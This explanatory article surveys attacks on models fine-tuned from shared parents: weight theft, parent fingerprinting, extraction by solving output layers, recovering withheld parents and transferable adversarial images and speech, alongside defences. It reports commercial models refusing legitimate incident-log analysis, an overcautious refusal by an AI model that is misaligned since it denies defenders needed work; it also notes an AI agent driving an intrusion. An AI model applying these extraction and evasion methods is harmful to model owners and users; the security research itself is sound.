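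A leak also exposes models built before it. Suppose one hospital adapts a restricted parent model in 2024, and another hospital leaks the parent's weights in 2026. Even if the first hospital's security is perfect, outsiders can now prepare attacks using a model closely related to its own. Further fine-tuning from the same parent preserves most of that similarity, so to remove it the hospital would have to start from a different parent, repeat the training on its private records and test everything again.

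The hospital also has to learn of the leak. An owner who shared weights with 20 named institutions can write to all of them, but they may have passed derived models on to others. An owner who used a gated download has only email addresses and the hub's incomplete parent labels.

### Protecting stored and running weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. It also defines five security levels according to the strongest attacker each should probably stop.

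| Security level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state's cyber forces | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
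| SL5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The study's main recommendations are to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely controlled systems and to reduce the number of people who can read them. According to the study, SL5 was out of reach at the time for any company that also wanted to offer its model to customers, and would probably need years of work and help from governments.

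These levels classify attackers by their people and money, and AI is changing how much attackers can do with both. The agent in the July intrusion carried out about 17,600 recorded actions in four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. Most of them failed, according to Forlini, but an agent can keep trying without tiring. An operation that needed ten specialists in 2024 may need far fewer now, so a company that met SL3 then may not stop the same criminals today.

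Encryption protects stored weights if the key is kept elsewhere. It helps less while the model runs, because the processor has to work with the decrypted weights. Confidential computing addresses this with a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. Nevo and colleagues recommend confidential computing for weights in use.

Another defence is to limit how fast data can leave the building, which Anthropic adopted in 2025 for its most capable models. The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the permitted speed. At one megabyte a second, the 350 gigabytes of GPT-3 would take

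350,000 ÷ 1 = 350,000 seconds, or about four days,

which gives the owner time to notice. But the median model downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had 406 million weights. At two bytes each it would be gone in under 14 minutes, and a 35-megabyte LoRA file in 35 seconds. The limit protects the largest parents well and does almost nothing for the small models that most organisations adapt.

None of this helps once the owner gives the file to a recipient with weaker security. *ProDiF* (2025) tries to make the file itself less useful to a thief. It is designed for networks made up of filters, small groups of weights that each respond to a particular pattern. The method measures how much each filter contributes to the model's usefulness on new kinds of data, then alters the weights of the most important filters in ordinary memory and keeps their true values in a trusted execution environment.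 This protected hardware supplies the true values for authorised users, so they get correct answers, but someone who copies the ordinary memory gets a damaged model.

An attacker might repair the damage by fine-tuning the stolen model, so *ProDiF* uses two nested calculations to choose alterations meant to keep the model damaged even after fine-tuning. In the experiments, a stolen copy's accuracy on its original task fell to nearly that of random guessing, and its ability to transfer to other kinds of data fell by 74.65%.

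These are strong results against a thief who wants a free model. An adversary who wants to attack derived models may need less of the model, since the weights outside the important filters are still readable and about a quarter of the transferability remains. The scheme also depends on the hardware being secure. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, extracts secrets from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. It requires physical access to the machine, which a recipient who runs the model on site already has.

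Fine-tuning poses a larger difficulty because it normally requires the weights. A hospital that only needs answers can use a protected copy, but one that wants to adapt the parent model has to train it. Either the training also takes place inside protected hardware, or the owner has to give the hospital the true weights.

### The dispute over open release

Since restricted weights often escape, some developers argue for publishing them from the start. Public weights let small organisations build on models that are expensive to train, and let outsiders look for faults that the maker missed or concealed. Hintersdorf and colleagues add that people can check a public model for evidence that it was trained on their data without permission. Their example is the picture agency Getty Images, which sued the maker of Stable Diffusion over the use of its photographs.

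The July intrusion gave this side an unexpected argument. Hugging Face needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but leading commercial models refused much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. The company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, and ran it on its own machines so that stolen credentials in the logs never left its control. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Delangue's business depends on open publishing, but the refusals were a real practical problem. Hugging Face also said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

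The main argument for withholding weights is that publication is permanent. A company that offers a model only as a service can block a dangerous user or correct a fault for everyone at once. After publishing the weights, it can do neither, and users can remove any restrictions it trained in. Hintersdorf and colleagues add that the attacks they survey are harder without the weights, though still possible to some extent.

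Much of the disagreement about open release is over what to compare it with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that it should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm that public weights add beyond what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. They found too little evidence to measure this risk for most kinds of misuse. The US government's telecommunications agency reached a similar view in July 2024 and recommended monitoring the risks without restricting publication. Models have become far more capable since then, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* that by August 2026 the United States was considering limits on open-weight models. American limits would not withdraw the Chinese models that are already the most downloaded.

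The marginal risk to the security of derived models depends on how many people would have the parent's weights anyway. Withholding a parent that three hospitals share keeps it from nearly every potential attacker, and barely reduces outside scrutiny if the hospitals let independent researchers examine it. Restricting a parent that goes to thousands of applicants mostly delays a leak, and Meta's weights leaked within a week. Developers who adapt such a widely shared parent would be wise to test their own model against an attacker who already has the parent's weights.

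## Identifying the parent and copying the derived model

An adversary can keep every popular parent model on one hard drive, but attacking a particular service requires the one it was built on. Some companies disclose their parent model. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, built its legal model Tenet on Kimi K3, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI亲儿子反水，认中国模型做「赛博义父」* (2026). Others don't, perhaps to keep their methods from competitors or because customers might object to the parent's origin.

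### How outsiders find an undisclosed parent

Sometimes the developer forgets to hide the parent model's name. In 2026 the coding company Cursor released Composer 2 as its own model, but developers soon linked it to an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, after one of them noticed an internal model name containing "kimi-k2p5" in the software's network traffic (硬核半导, 2026, *这就是Kimi”!马斯克冲上热搜,两度点赞中国AI公司月之暗面*). Cursor then confirmed that it had started from an open model, and said that about three quarters of the total computation had gone into its own training. Kimi K2.5's licence requires very large commercial products to display the model's name, so leaving it out also raised a licensing question. Moonshot said that Cursor had commercial permission through Fireworks AI.

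A dispute in July 2025 was harder to settle. An anonymous group called HonestAGI compared Pangu Pro MoE, a language model whose weights Huawei had just published, with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B. The group measured the spread of the weights in each attention layer and found that the pattern across layers had a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei denied that it had trained its model from another company's. The correlation is some evidence that Pangu was derived from Qwen, but models built in similar ways might also show it, and outsiders cannot see Huawei's training records.

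Asking a service which model it runs proves little, because developers can train in any answer they like and many models answer "ChatGPT" as a result of web text in their training data. Token counts are a better clue. Derived models usually keep the parent's rules for splitting text into tokens, and services that charge by the token report a count for every request. An outsider can run the same text through each candidate's public rules and discard the candidates whose counts differ. This narrows the search to a family of models, but often no further, because members of a family often share the same rules.

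### Fingerprinting an image classifier

*Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to identify the parent of an image classifier that returns only its top answer, such as "dog". The adversary needs a list of candidate parents and their weights, but doesn't need to know anything about the classifier's training data.

The method relies on pairs of pictures that look different to a person but nearly identical to one candidate's backbone. The adversary starts with an ordinary photograph, x, and a plain grey image. If F(x) stands for the features that the candidate's backbone computes from x, the adversary adjusts the grey image, x′, to make the distance

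‖F(x′) − F(x)‖

as small as possible. This takes 30,000 small steps, all on the adversary's own computer. The result usually looks like coloured noise. As a check, the adversary runs both pictures through the complete candidate and discards x′ if the answers differ.

The adversary then sends the noise and the photograph to the service. If the service uses this candidate's backbone, its output layer receives almost the same features for both and will probably give them the same label. With any other backbone, there is no particular reason for the labels to match. The adversary repeats this with many pairs for each candidate and picks the candidate with the highest share of matching labels.

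Chen and colleagues built 126 classifiers from seven public parents, using six datasets and freezing the backbones. With 100 pairs for each candidate, the method named the right parent all 126 times. Fifty pairs were enough for the same result, which makes

2 × 50 × 7 = 700 queries.

This is fewer than the thousand or more queries that a black-box attack typically needs to make one misleading picture. The number of queries grows with the number of candidates, so 100 candidates would take 10,000 queries. The adversary can compute the pairs once and reuse them against other services.

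Services with few possible answers are harder to fingerprint, because labels often match by chance. Chen and colleagues tested pairs made for VGG19, an image model, on three classifiers built from the closely related VGG16. Between 4% and 13% of the pairs matched when the classifiers sorted pictures into 100 classes, compared with 66% to 86% when they only distinguished dogs from cats. VGG16, the true parent, still scored higher, but an adversary who didn't have it on their list of candidates could easily have mistaken VGG19 for the parent.

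To avoid such mistakes, the method identifies no parent if the best score falls below a threshold. The researchers tested this with 18 classifiers whose parent was not among the candidates and 36 that had no parent. The method correctly identified no parent for 13 of the 18 and 31 of the 36, so it wrongly identified a candidate as the parent in 10 of the 54 cases.

Changing the backbone also weakens the fingerprint. When developers discarded the last two blocks of layers, accuracy fell from 100% to 66%, since the later layers contain most of what distinguishes one parent from another. Fine-tuning generally lowered accuracy too, especially for parents such as ResNet-18, which contain layers that rescale features using running averages of the data. Those averages shift during fine-tuning, even if the other weights barely change.

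### Comparing two sets of weights

An investigator who has the weights of both models can test for a relationship much more directly. The simplest case is two LoRA models built on the same parent. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, subtract one from the other. The parent cancels out:

(W₀ + M₁) − (W₀ + M₂) = M₁ − M₂

where each M is one developer's change, the product BA of two thin matrices. If the ranks are 8 and 16, the difference has a rank of at most 24. For unrelated matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, it would normally have the full rank of 4,096, so the test hardly needs a threshold. Horwitz and colleagues slipped a descendant of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 into a set of descendants of version 1.5, and its differences from all the others had full rank.

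Full fine-tuning can change every direction, so this test no longer works. A method published in January 2026 by Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, instead examines whether the change in the weights accounts for the change in behaviour. It builds a third model from the suspected parent P, the suspected child C and the weights from which P's own training began:

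third model = starting weights + P − C.

This third model is meant to contain what the child lost or altered. The researchers run all three models on the same test inputs and convert each model's responses into a list of numbers. A small trained network combines the child's list with the third model's, and the test scores how closely the result resembles the parent's list. In families of small image classifiers, true parent-child pairs typically scored between 0.83 and 0.88, grandparents around 0.55, and unrelated models below 0.2.

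For language models, the researchers used 300 prompts with five answers to each. The method detected 97% of true relationships in a family based on Llama 3.1, with a false alarm rate of 2%, and 99% in one based on Qwen 2.5, with a rate of 1%. An older method that compares only the weights detected about 80%, with false alarm rates of 21% to 33%.

The Llama experiment tested only whether the method can link a model to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1, not to the original. Meta has not published the random weights from which Llama 3.1 was trained, so the researchers used Llama 3.1 itself as the starting weights and treated its first fine-tuned descendants as the parents. A small false-alarm rate also becomes a problem in large searches. Comparing one parent with all 3.27 million models on Hugging Face at a rate of 1% to 2% would produce 33,000 to 65,000 false matches, although differences in architecture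 would rule out most of them.

### Lineage tests and licence enforcement

Owners of parent models have the most obvious use for these tests. A licence may forbid commercial use or require credit, and an owner cannot enforce either term without showing where the derived model came from. Chen and colleagues propose their fingerprints for this purpose because the fingerprints work on a service whose weights are hidden. Shang and colleagues imagine a longer procedure in which the owner gathers suspicious answers through ordinary queries, asks a court for access to the weights, and has a trusted authority run the lineage test.

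A dishonest developer can try to hide which parent a model came from through distillation, which means training a new network to imitate the old one's answers. The new network can have a different architecture and need not inherit any weights. Shang and colleagues respond by distilling the suspect back into the parent's architecture before testing it. In their experiment, the original model had 90% accuracy. The method detected 76% of cases when the imitation had 65% accuracy, and 36% when it had 49%. But the imitation was a tiny network with three convolutional layers, and a real thief could use a better one.

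Someone might also falsely claim to have made a successful model's parent, by copying its grandparent, presenting the copy as their own work and demanding credit or payment. Shang and colleagues tested whether their scores separate direct parents from more distant relatives and unrelated models. The results ranged from 0.95 to 0.999 depending on the model family, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

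### Copying a service from its answers

An adversary who knows the parent may next try to copy the derived model. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes accurate copies, which give correct answers, from faithful ones, which give the same answers as the original, including its mistakes. A thief who wants to sell a rival service needs accuracy, but an adversary who wants to attack the original with altered inputs needs fidelity, because inputs that fool a faithful copy are more likely to fool the original too.

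The usual way to copy a service is to send it many inputs and train a new model on the answers. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, showed how much a public parent helps. They assumed that both the service and the attacker had started from a large pre-trained language model such as BERT. The attacker then needed no real training data, and even random sequences of words worked as queries on several tasks. Because the parent already handles language, the copy only has to learn the task from the answers.

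### Solving for the output layer

If the developer froze the backbone, the adversary can calculate the missing part exactly. The service turns an input into a list of d features, h, and its output layer turns these into scores:

z = Wh + b

W is the output layer's matrix, with one row for each possible answer, and b is a list of offsets. The adversary can compute h by running the same input through the public backbone. If the service returns z, only W and b are unknown. Each answer has d weights and one offset, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for W and b.

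Take a backbone with two features and consider one answer's score, z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b. The adversary sends three inputs:

| Features computed from the parent | Score from the service | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | w₁ + 2w₂ + b = 3 |
| (2, 1) | 6 | 2w₁ + w₂ + b = 6 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 3w₁ + 4w₂ + b = 5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₁ − w₂ = 3. Subtracting the first from the third gives 2w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, or w₁ + w₂ = 1. So w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, and the first equation then gives b = 3.

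The queries are suitable if each adds new information. If the third input had produced the features (3, 0), its score would have been 9. Subtracting the first equation would then have given 2w₁ − 2w₂ = 6, which only repeats w₁ − w₂ = 3. Real inputs with hundreds of features rarely produce redundant equations, and the adversary can send a few extra inputs in case some do.

Each query returns the scores for all possible answers, so a model with more answers doesn't take more queries to copy. The pet classifier described earlier has 2,048 features and 37 breeds. An adversary could recover all 75,813 numbers in its output layer with 2,049 pictures.

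Many services return probabilities instead of scores. They usually compute them by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The total cancels when the adversary compares two answers:

ln p₂ − ln p₁ = z₂ − z₁

If a service gives "dog" a probability of 0.881 and "cat" 0.119, the dog score is higher by ln(0.881 ÷ 0.119) ≈ 2. The adversary can solve for these differences in the same way. The original scores remain unknown, but the copy behaves identically because adding the same amount to every score does not change the probabilities.

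### What fine-tuning does to the calculation

*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) tested this on text classifiers built from BERT, whose base version has 768 features. One task was to tell positive sentences from negative ones, and the other was to identify which of three relations held between two sentences. The table shows how often the copy agreed with the service.

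| Task | Backbone | Queries | Service's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | Frozen | 769 | 75% | 100% |
| Positive or negative | Fine-tuned | 1,821 | 91% | 83% |
| Relation between sentences | Frozen | 1,536 | 43% | 100% |
| Relation between sentences | Fine-tuned | 3,456 | 83% | 44% |

The services that were copied perfectly performed poorly. Few developers would deploy a classifier that is right 43% of the time when guessing would be right 33% of the time, so most would fine-tune the backbone. The features that the adversary computes from the parent are then only approximate, which makes the calculation unreliable. On the harder task, agreement was not far above chance.

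Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues partly repaired this by combining the two approaches. They first trained a copy of the parent on the service's answers, which moved its features closer to the service's, and then solved for the output layer from those features. With 6,734 to 39,270 queries, depending on the task, the combination matched or beat the accuracy of training alone in 17 of 18 cases, but by at most three percentage points, so most of the copy's accuracy came from training. With one or two thousand queries, training alone was usually better.

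### Hiding scores and limiting queries

If a service returns only labels, the adversary can't get equations directly from its answers. From the label "dog", the adversary learns that the dog score was the highest, but not by how much. The adversary could still blend a dog picture gradually into a cat picture and search for the point where the label changes. The two scores are equal there, which gives one equation. If finding each such point takes 20 queries, copying the pet classifier's output layer would take about 1.5 million queries instead of 2,049.

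Training a copy on labels alone is more practical. *MeaeQ* (2023) attacks BERT-based services this way, drawing its queries from a large public text collection that doesn't overlap with the service's private data. Hiding the scores doesn't keep the parent from being identified either, since Chen and colleagues' fingerprints work with labels alone.

Rounding the probabilities or adding a little noise is a milder defence. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues expected such measures to work against their calculation but did not test them. They were more doubtful about detecting strange queries, because their attack works with ordinary sentences like those a customer would send.

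With a limit of 100 queries a day, an adversary would need about three weeks to make the 2,049 queries required to copy the pet classifier, or less with several accounts. The limit would be a much stronger obstacle to an attack that needs 39,000 queries, so query limits protect fine-tuned models better than frozen ones.

Large language models also expose part of their output layer, because they turn a few thousand features into scores for many thousands of possible next words, and the pattern in those scores reveals the number of features. *Stealing part of a production language model* (2024) used this pattern to recover the whole final matrix of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 and without knowing a parent, although the features were mixed together in an unknown way. The number of features, 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage, is exact, and an adversary looking for a parent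 could use it to rule out candidates with a different number.

### How close the parent's weights are

The attacks above leave the fine-tuned backbone unknown. In *Revealing Secrets From Pre-trained Models*, Al Rafi, Feng and Jeon (2022) measured how much of it an adversary could infer from the parent. They compared weights in large BERT-type models before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed the weights of the Hugging Face and Meta models by less than 0.002. Weights in models from different publishers differed by 0.075 to 0.1 on average, roughly 40 to 50 times as much. Nvidia's published fine-tuned weights differed more from their parent's, by about 0.025 on average, but the difference was again small when the researchers ran Nvidia's training script.

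These models had trained for at most three passes through the data, with small steps. The researchers also trained one for 30 passes, and the average change in the layer they tracked never exceeded 0.0015. Developers who train the parent much further, as Cursor says it did, may change the weights more. Even when the parent's weights are a close estimate of the derived model's, they lack the changes from the developer's own training, and small changes can matter a great deal.

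Al Rafi and colleagues assumed that an adversary looking for those changes has much more access than a customer, either holding the device that runs the model or administering the cloud server. The adversary first identifies the parent by timing each small operation on the graphics processor, since different publishers' software produces different timing patterns. A classifier trained on these patterns named the publisher correctly 96% of the time. *Energon* (2025) examines a processor's power use and temperature for similar clues.

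The adversary then reads selected bits of the weights from memory, for example by monitoring the connections between chips. Knowing the parent makes it unnecessary to read most of the bits. If a parent's weight is 0.018 and the derived model's is 0.01908, their stored values begin with the same bits, and the adversary needs to check only two bits. The adversary can also skip weights very close to zero. The researchers estimated that an adversary could leave out 90% of the weights and 85% of the bits. They calculated this from the two files, without reading bits from a running machine.

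They also trained copies on 87,589 of the service's answers. The copy built on the correct parent gave identical outputs on all ten test inputs, compared with nine for copies built on other parents. It is reasonable to expect the right parent to help, but a difference of one answer is very weak evidence that it does.

### Copying LoRA models

An adversary copying a model fine-tuned with LoRA has far fewer parameters to recover than with full fine-tuning. The adversary cannot solve for them directly, as with an output layer, because LoRA changes many layers and those changes affect one another. But the adversary can attach a new adapter to the same parent model and train it on the service's answers.

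*StolenLoRA* (2025) did this with image classifiers. A language model wrote descriptions of suitable pictures, an image generator made the pictures, and the attack chose which ones to send to the service. The paper reported a success rate of up to 96.6% with 10,000 queries, even when the attacker used a different parent. This suggests that knowing the exact parent helps but is not essential for copying what a classifier does. It matters more to an attacker who wants the copy to have the same internal features and weaknesses.

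A thief who steals the finished weights can skip the training and subtract the parent's weights from them, as with the leaked Mistral model, then store the difference as a small adapter file.

### Recovering an unpublished parent from its descendants

The subtraction also works in reverse. Suppose a company keeps its parent model private but publishes several LoRA versions, each with the change already folded into the weights. Horwitz and colleagues showed that outsiders can recover the parent from these versions alone. Every published matrix has the form

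Wᵢ = W₀ + Mᵢ

where W₀ is the same each time and each Mᵢ has a low rank. Two versions are not enough, because their difference can be divided between M₁ and M₂ in many ways. With more versions, the choices that fit all of them narrow down to the true parent.

The method, called Spectral DeTuning, starts by averaging the published matrices to get a rough guess at W₀. It subtracts the guess from each matrix and keeps only the strongest r directions of what remains to estimate each developer's change. It then subtracts these estimates from the published matrices and averages the results to get a better guess. It repeats these steps until the guess stops changing. The method doesn't require training data or running the models. An adversary who doesn't know the ranks can work them out from the differences between pairs of published matrices.

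Five versions, made with adapters that hobbyists had published online, were enough to recover Stable Diffusion 1.5 almost perfectly. For Mistral 7B, a language model, the researchers used 12 versions trained on example conversations and 8 trained on human preferences. Recovering Mistral took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics processors. Averaging the versions was far less precise.

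All the recovered parents were public, which let the researchers check their answers. At the time they knew of no company that had withheld a parent while publishing several LoRA versions of it. Developers often use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and recovering a withheld parent would undo that training. It would also give outsiders the starting weights of every private model built on the same parent.

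Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, and an owner cannot recall versions that people have already downloaded. An owner can avoid the problem by publishing only one version. Full fine-tuning also blocks this method because its changes are not low-rank, and the researchers left that case unsolved.

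## Images and speech altered on the parent to fool the derived model

An adversary who knows which parent a service was built on can use their own copy of that parent to make an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. They don't need to copy the service to fool it, and they send it only the finished file. Pictures and sound suit this attack because a pixel or a sound sample can change by an amount nobody notices. Words can't be changed that subtly, so attacks on language models are usually jailbreaks instead.

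### Moving an image's features

Arakelyan and colleagues call their simplest version the backbone attack. It needs only the public backbone and an ordinary image. With F(x) again standing for the backbone's features of an image x, the adversary looks for an altered image x′ that makes

loss = 1 − cos(F(x′), F(x))

as large as possible. The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. To calculate it, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products and divide by the lengths of both lists. For the features (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the loss is 0.04. For two identical lists, the cosine is 1 and the loss is zero.

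The adversary works out how the loss responds to each pixel, changes every pixel's value by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. After each step, they limit each pixel's total change to a chosen bound, ε, so that the picture still looks the same to a person.

This search can't start from the original image. The loss there is zero, the lowest value it can take, so the slope is zero in every direction and doesn't show which way to move. The adversary therefore adds a little random noise first. The slope is then small but no longer zero, which is enough because the method uses only its sign.

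### Why frozen backbones are exposed

As with the fingerprints described earlier, an output layer on a frozen backbone gives the same answer to images with the same features, whatever its weights are. An adversary therefore has to change the features to change the answer, and can use the public backbone to work out exactly how.

Changing the features doesn't always change a classifier's output. Suppose two companies build dog-and-cat classifiers on the same backbone, which computes two features, h₁ and h₂. Each classifier outputs "dog" when its dog score exceeds its cat score. The attack changes a dog photograph's features from (3, 4) to (2, 5).

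| Company | Dog score minus cat score | Original photograph | Altered photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | h₁ − h₂ + 2 | 1, so "dog" | −1, so "cat" |
| B | h₁ + h₂ − 6 | 1, so "dog" | 1, so "dog" |

The same picture fools company A's model but not company B's. An adversary who can't see the output layers doesn't know in advance which models it will fool, but a large change in the features is likely to cross a decision boundary in many classifiers, especially those with many possible answers.

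An adversary who wants a particular wrong answer could instead try to alter the dog photograph so that the backbone computes the same features for it as for a real cat photograph. If the match were exact, every classifier on that frozen backbone would give both photographs the same answer. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) pursues this harder aim and counts any answer other than the chosen one as a failure, even if it is wrong.

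Full fine-tuning breaks the argument because the target no longer computes F. It computes some other features, F′, and images that match under F may differ under F′. For a small alteration δ, the change in the target's features is roughly

J′δ = Jδ + (J′ − J)δ

where J and J′ are tables of slopes, showing how each feature responds to each pixel in the parent and in the derived model. The adversary chose δ to have a large effect through J. If fine-tuning changed the slopes only a little, the last term is small and most of the effect survives. If it changed them a lot, the last term may cancel the effect.

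### What an adversary gains from knowing the target

To measure how well such attacks carry over in practice, Arakelyan and colleagues trained 352 classifiers on 21 public backbones. They used four image collections, two of everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), one of flowers and one of pets. For each collection, they added either one or three new layers on top of the backbone, then tuned either all the weights or only the new layers.

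They then attacked each classifier in about 20,000 comparisons, using proxy models, which an adversary trains as stand-ins for the target. The proxies were other classifiers built on the same backbone. Some matched the target in every respect, and others used the wrong pictures, the wrong kind of tuning or the wrong number of layers. The drop in success with each mismatch shows how much knowing that detail helps the attacker.

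Attacks weakened most when the adversary didn't know whether the developer had tuned all the weights or only the new layers. Not knowing the choice of pictures had the second-largest effect, and not knowing the number of new layers hardly mattered. When the developer had tuned only the new layers, proxy attacks were nearly as effective as white-box attacks, which use the target's own weights. Proxy attacks were much weaker against fully fine-tuned targets, and knowing more about such a target barely helped.

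The backbone attack did better than nearly all the proxy attacks. Arakelyan and colleagues report that it worked well regardless of the tuning, which doesn't follow from the argument about frozen backbones. Perhaps fine-tuning moves a proxy and the target away from the parent in different directions, leaving the parent closer to the target than the proxy is.

A further experiment compared an adversary who has only the backbone's weights with one who knows everything about the target's training except the weights. It used two sets of classifiers that differed only in batch size, the number of images processed at each training step, with one set serving as proxies for attacking the other. On average, the backbone alone was at least as useful as a matching proxy. This shows, for this one backbone, that an adversary who already has the parent gains little from learning how else the target was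 trained. Both sets started from the same backbone, a ResNet-50, so the proxies contained its weights too, and the experiment doesn't test an adversary who lacks the parent.

### Testing the headline comparison

Arakelyan and colleagues also say that their attack surpasses a strong black-box attack with a sizeable query budget. They compared it with Square, an efficient method that changes random square patches of the picture and keeps the changes that help. However, they allowed Square only 10 queries per picture, while they themselves call 1,000 to 100,000 usual.

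Ten queries might be a fair limit for a service that quickly blocks suspicious customers. The experiment doesn't show which attack would work better against a service that allows thousands. The backbone attack would still need no queries in advance, and an adversary could use its result as the starting point for a black-box search. The comparison with white-box attacks is the stronger finding because it doesn't depend on how many queries Square is allowed.

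The success rates also need careful interpretation, because the researchers count an attack as successful whenever the target's answer is wrong, even on pictures the target would have got wrong anyway. The table gives their average transfer success rates for three of the backbones, along with the error rate from random guessing.

| Backbone and its pre-training exercise | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
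|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, restoring colour | 89.0% | 99.0% | 24.9% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-50, matching altered views of a picture (SimCLR) | 51.6% | 65.9% | 30.3% | 44.1% |
| DeiT-Small, self-distillation (DINO) | 63.4% | 85.1% | 26.6% | 47.3% |
| Random guessing, with no attack | 90.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Under attack, the AlexNet classifiers did about as badly as guessing on the two CIFAR datasets. Without their error rates on unaltered images, readers cannot tell how much of this poor performance the attack caused. The paper also takes its bound ε from earlier studies without giving the number, so its rates are hard to compare with other work.

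An average is also a poor guide to a single attempt. Katzir and Elovici, cited by Arakelyan and colleagues, found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular altered image will fool an unseen model. This uncertainty matters much less to an attacker who can send the same picture to a hundred services than to one who has a single chance to get past a face scanner.

### One pattern for every picture

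Earlier work had found a way to make attacks survive full fine-tuning. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), Ban and Dong measured how much each layer's weights changed during fine-tuning. The first layers, which detect edges and textures, changed least because almost every image task needs them. Their attack, L4A, therefore drives the first layer's outputs as high as possible instead of targeting the final features.

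L4A also produces a single faint pattern that can be added to any picture, so the adversary can prepare it before the derived model exists. The pattern changes each pixel by at most 5% of the full brightness range. Ban and Dong computed such patterns on three public parents and tested them on models fine-tuned for ten tasks. The average success rates were 72.20% and 77.80% for two ResNets and 95.30% for a vision transformer, a newer kind of network. These rates again include the models' ordinary mistakes. They also varied widely by task, from 11% to 95% on one ResNet.

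Attacks on the middle layers worked best on the parent's original images, but after fine-tuning, the most effective attacks were those on the earliest layers. An attack that works best in tests on the parent may therefore be a poor choice against models derived from it.

More recent work suggests that a shared parent also matters beyond these classifiers. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared detectors of faked images and found that one attack transferred better between detectors with the same backbone, while another depended more on shared pre-training and data. According to its analysis, a failed attack in a test may only mean that the stand-in model was a bad match for the target. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) applies the same idea to private models that read electrical recordings of the brain, again without querying them.

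### Defending image classifiers

The least demanding defence for a developer would be to freeze the backbone and train only the output layer on altered pictures. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this on a traffic-sign classifier in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, using L4A and the later AdvEncoder attack. Both attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average. The attacker knows every weight below the output layer, and that small layer can do little to correct features that are already distorted.

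Cleaning up the images first didn't work much better. Zhou and colleagues tried 19 kinds of processing, including blur, added noise and compression. AdvEncoder still succeeded more than 40% of the time against the strongest settings, and some of the processing did more harm than the attack. Removing weights from the backbone barely weakened the attacks until 60% of the weights were gone, and by then accuracy on unaltered images had fallen by nearly 30%.

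Their own method, Gen-AF, trains the backbone as well. It first trains on altered pictures, changing the backbone in very small steps so that it keeps what it learned in pre-training. It then finds the layers that contribute least to resisting attacks and retrains only those on ordinary pictures. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, report that Gen-AF raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 81.99% to 68.69%. Few companies would accept that many more mistakes in normal use to guard against an attack that may never happen.

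Lei and colleagues avoid most of this loss by running three networks together. The developer trains two different public backbones on altered pictures and a private network on ordinary local pictures. Each network's vote is weighted by its confidence, which for the private network tends to be high on ordinary pictures and low on altered ones. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the AdvEncoder attack rose from 22.41% to 78.27%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures was almost unchanged, at 93.57% compared with 93.34%.

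Part of this protection probably comes from the private network, which has no public parent for the adversary to study. But a developer who can train a good network from local data has less need for a shared parent, and the service has to run three networks on every picture.

Publishers could also harden the parent before sharing it, but this might help attackers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 image models and found that adversarial examples made on hardened models transfer better to other models than those made on ordinary ones.

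### Speech recognisers and their parents

An image classifier's parent was often trained for a different task, so an adversary can only disturb the parent's features and hope that the classifier makes a mistake. A speech recogniser's parent already turns speech into text, so the adversary can use it to search directly for noise that causes transcription mistakes.

Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, fine-tuned four public recognisers, including two versions of OpenAI's Whisper, for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, with about 30 hours of recordings for each language. They then altered test recordings using only the parents. They measured the damage with the word error rate:

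word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words spoken

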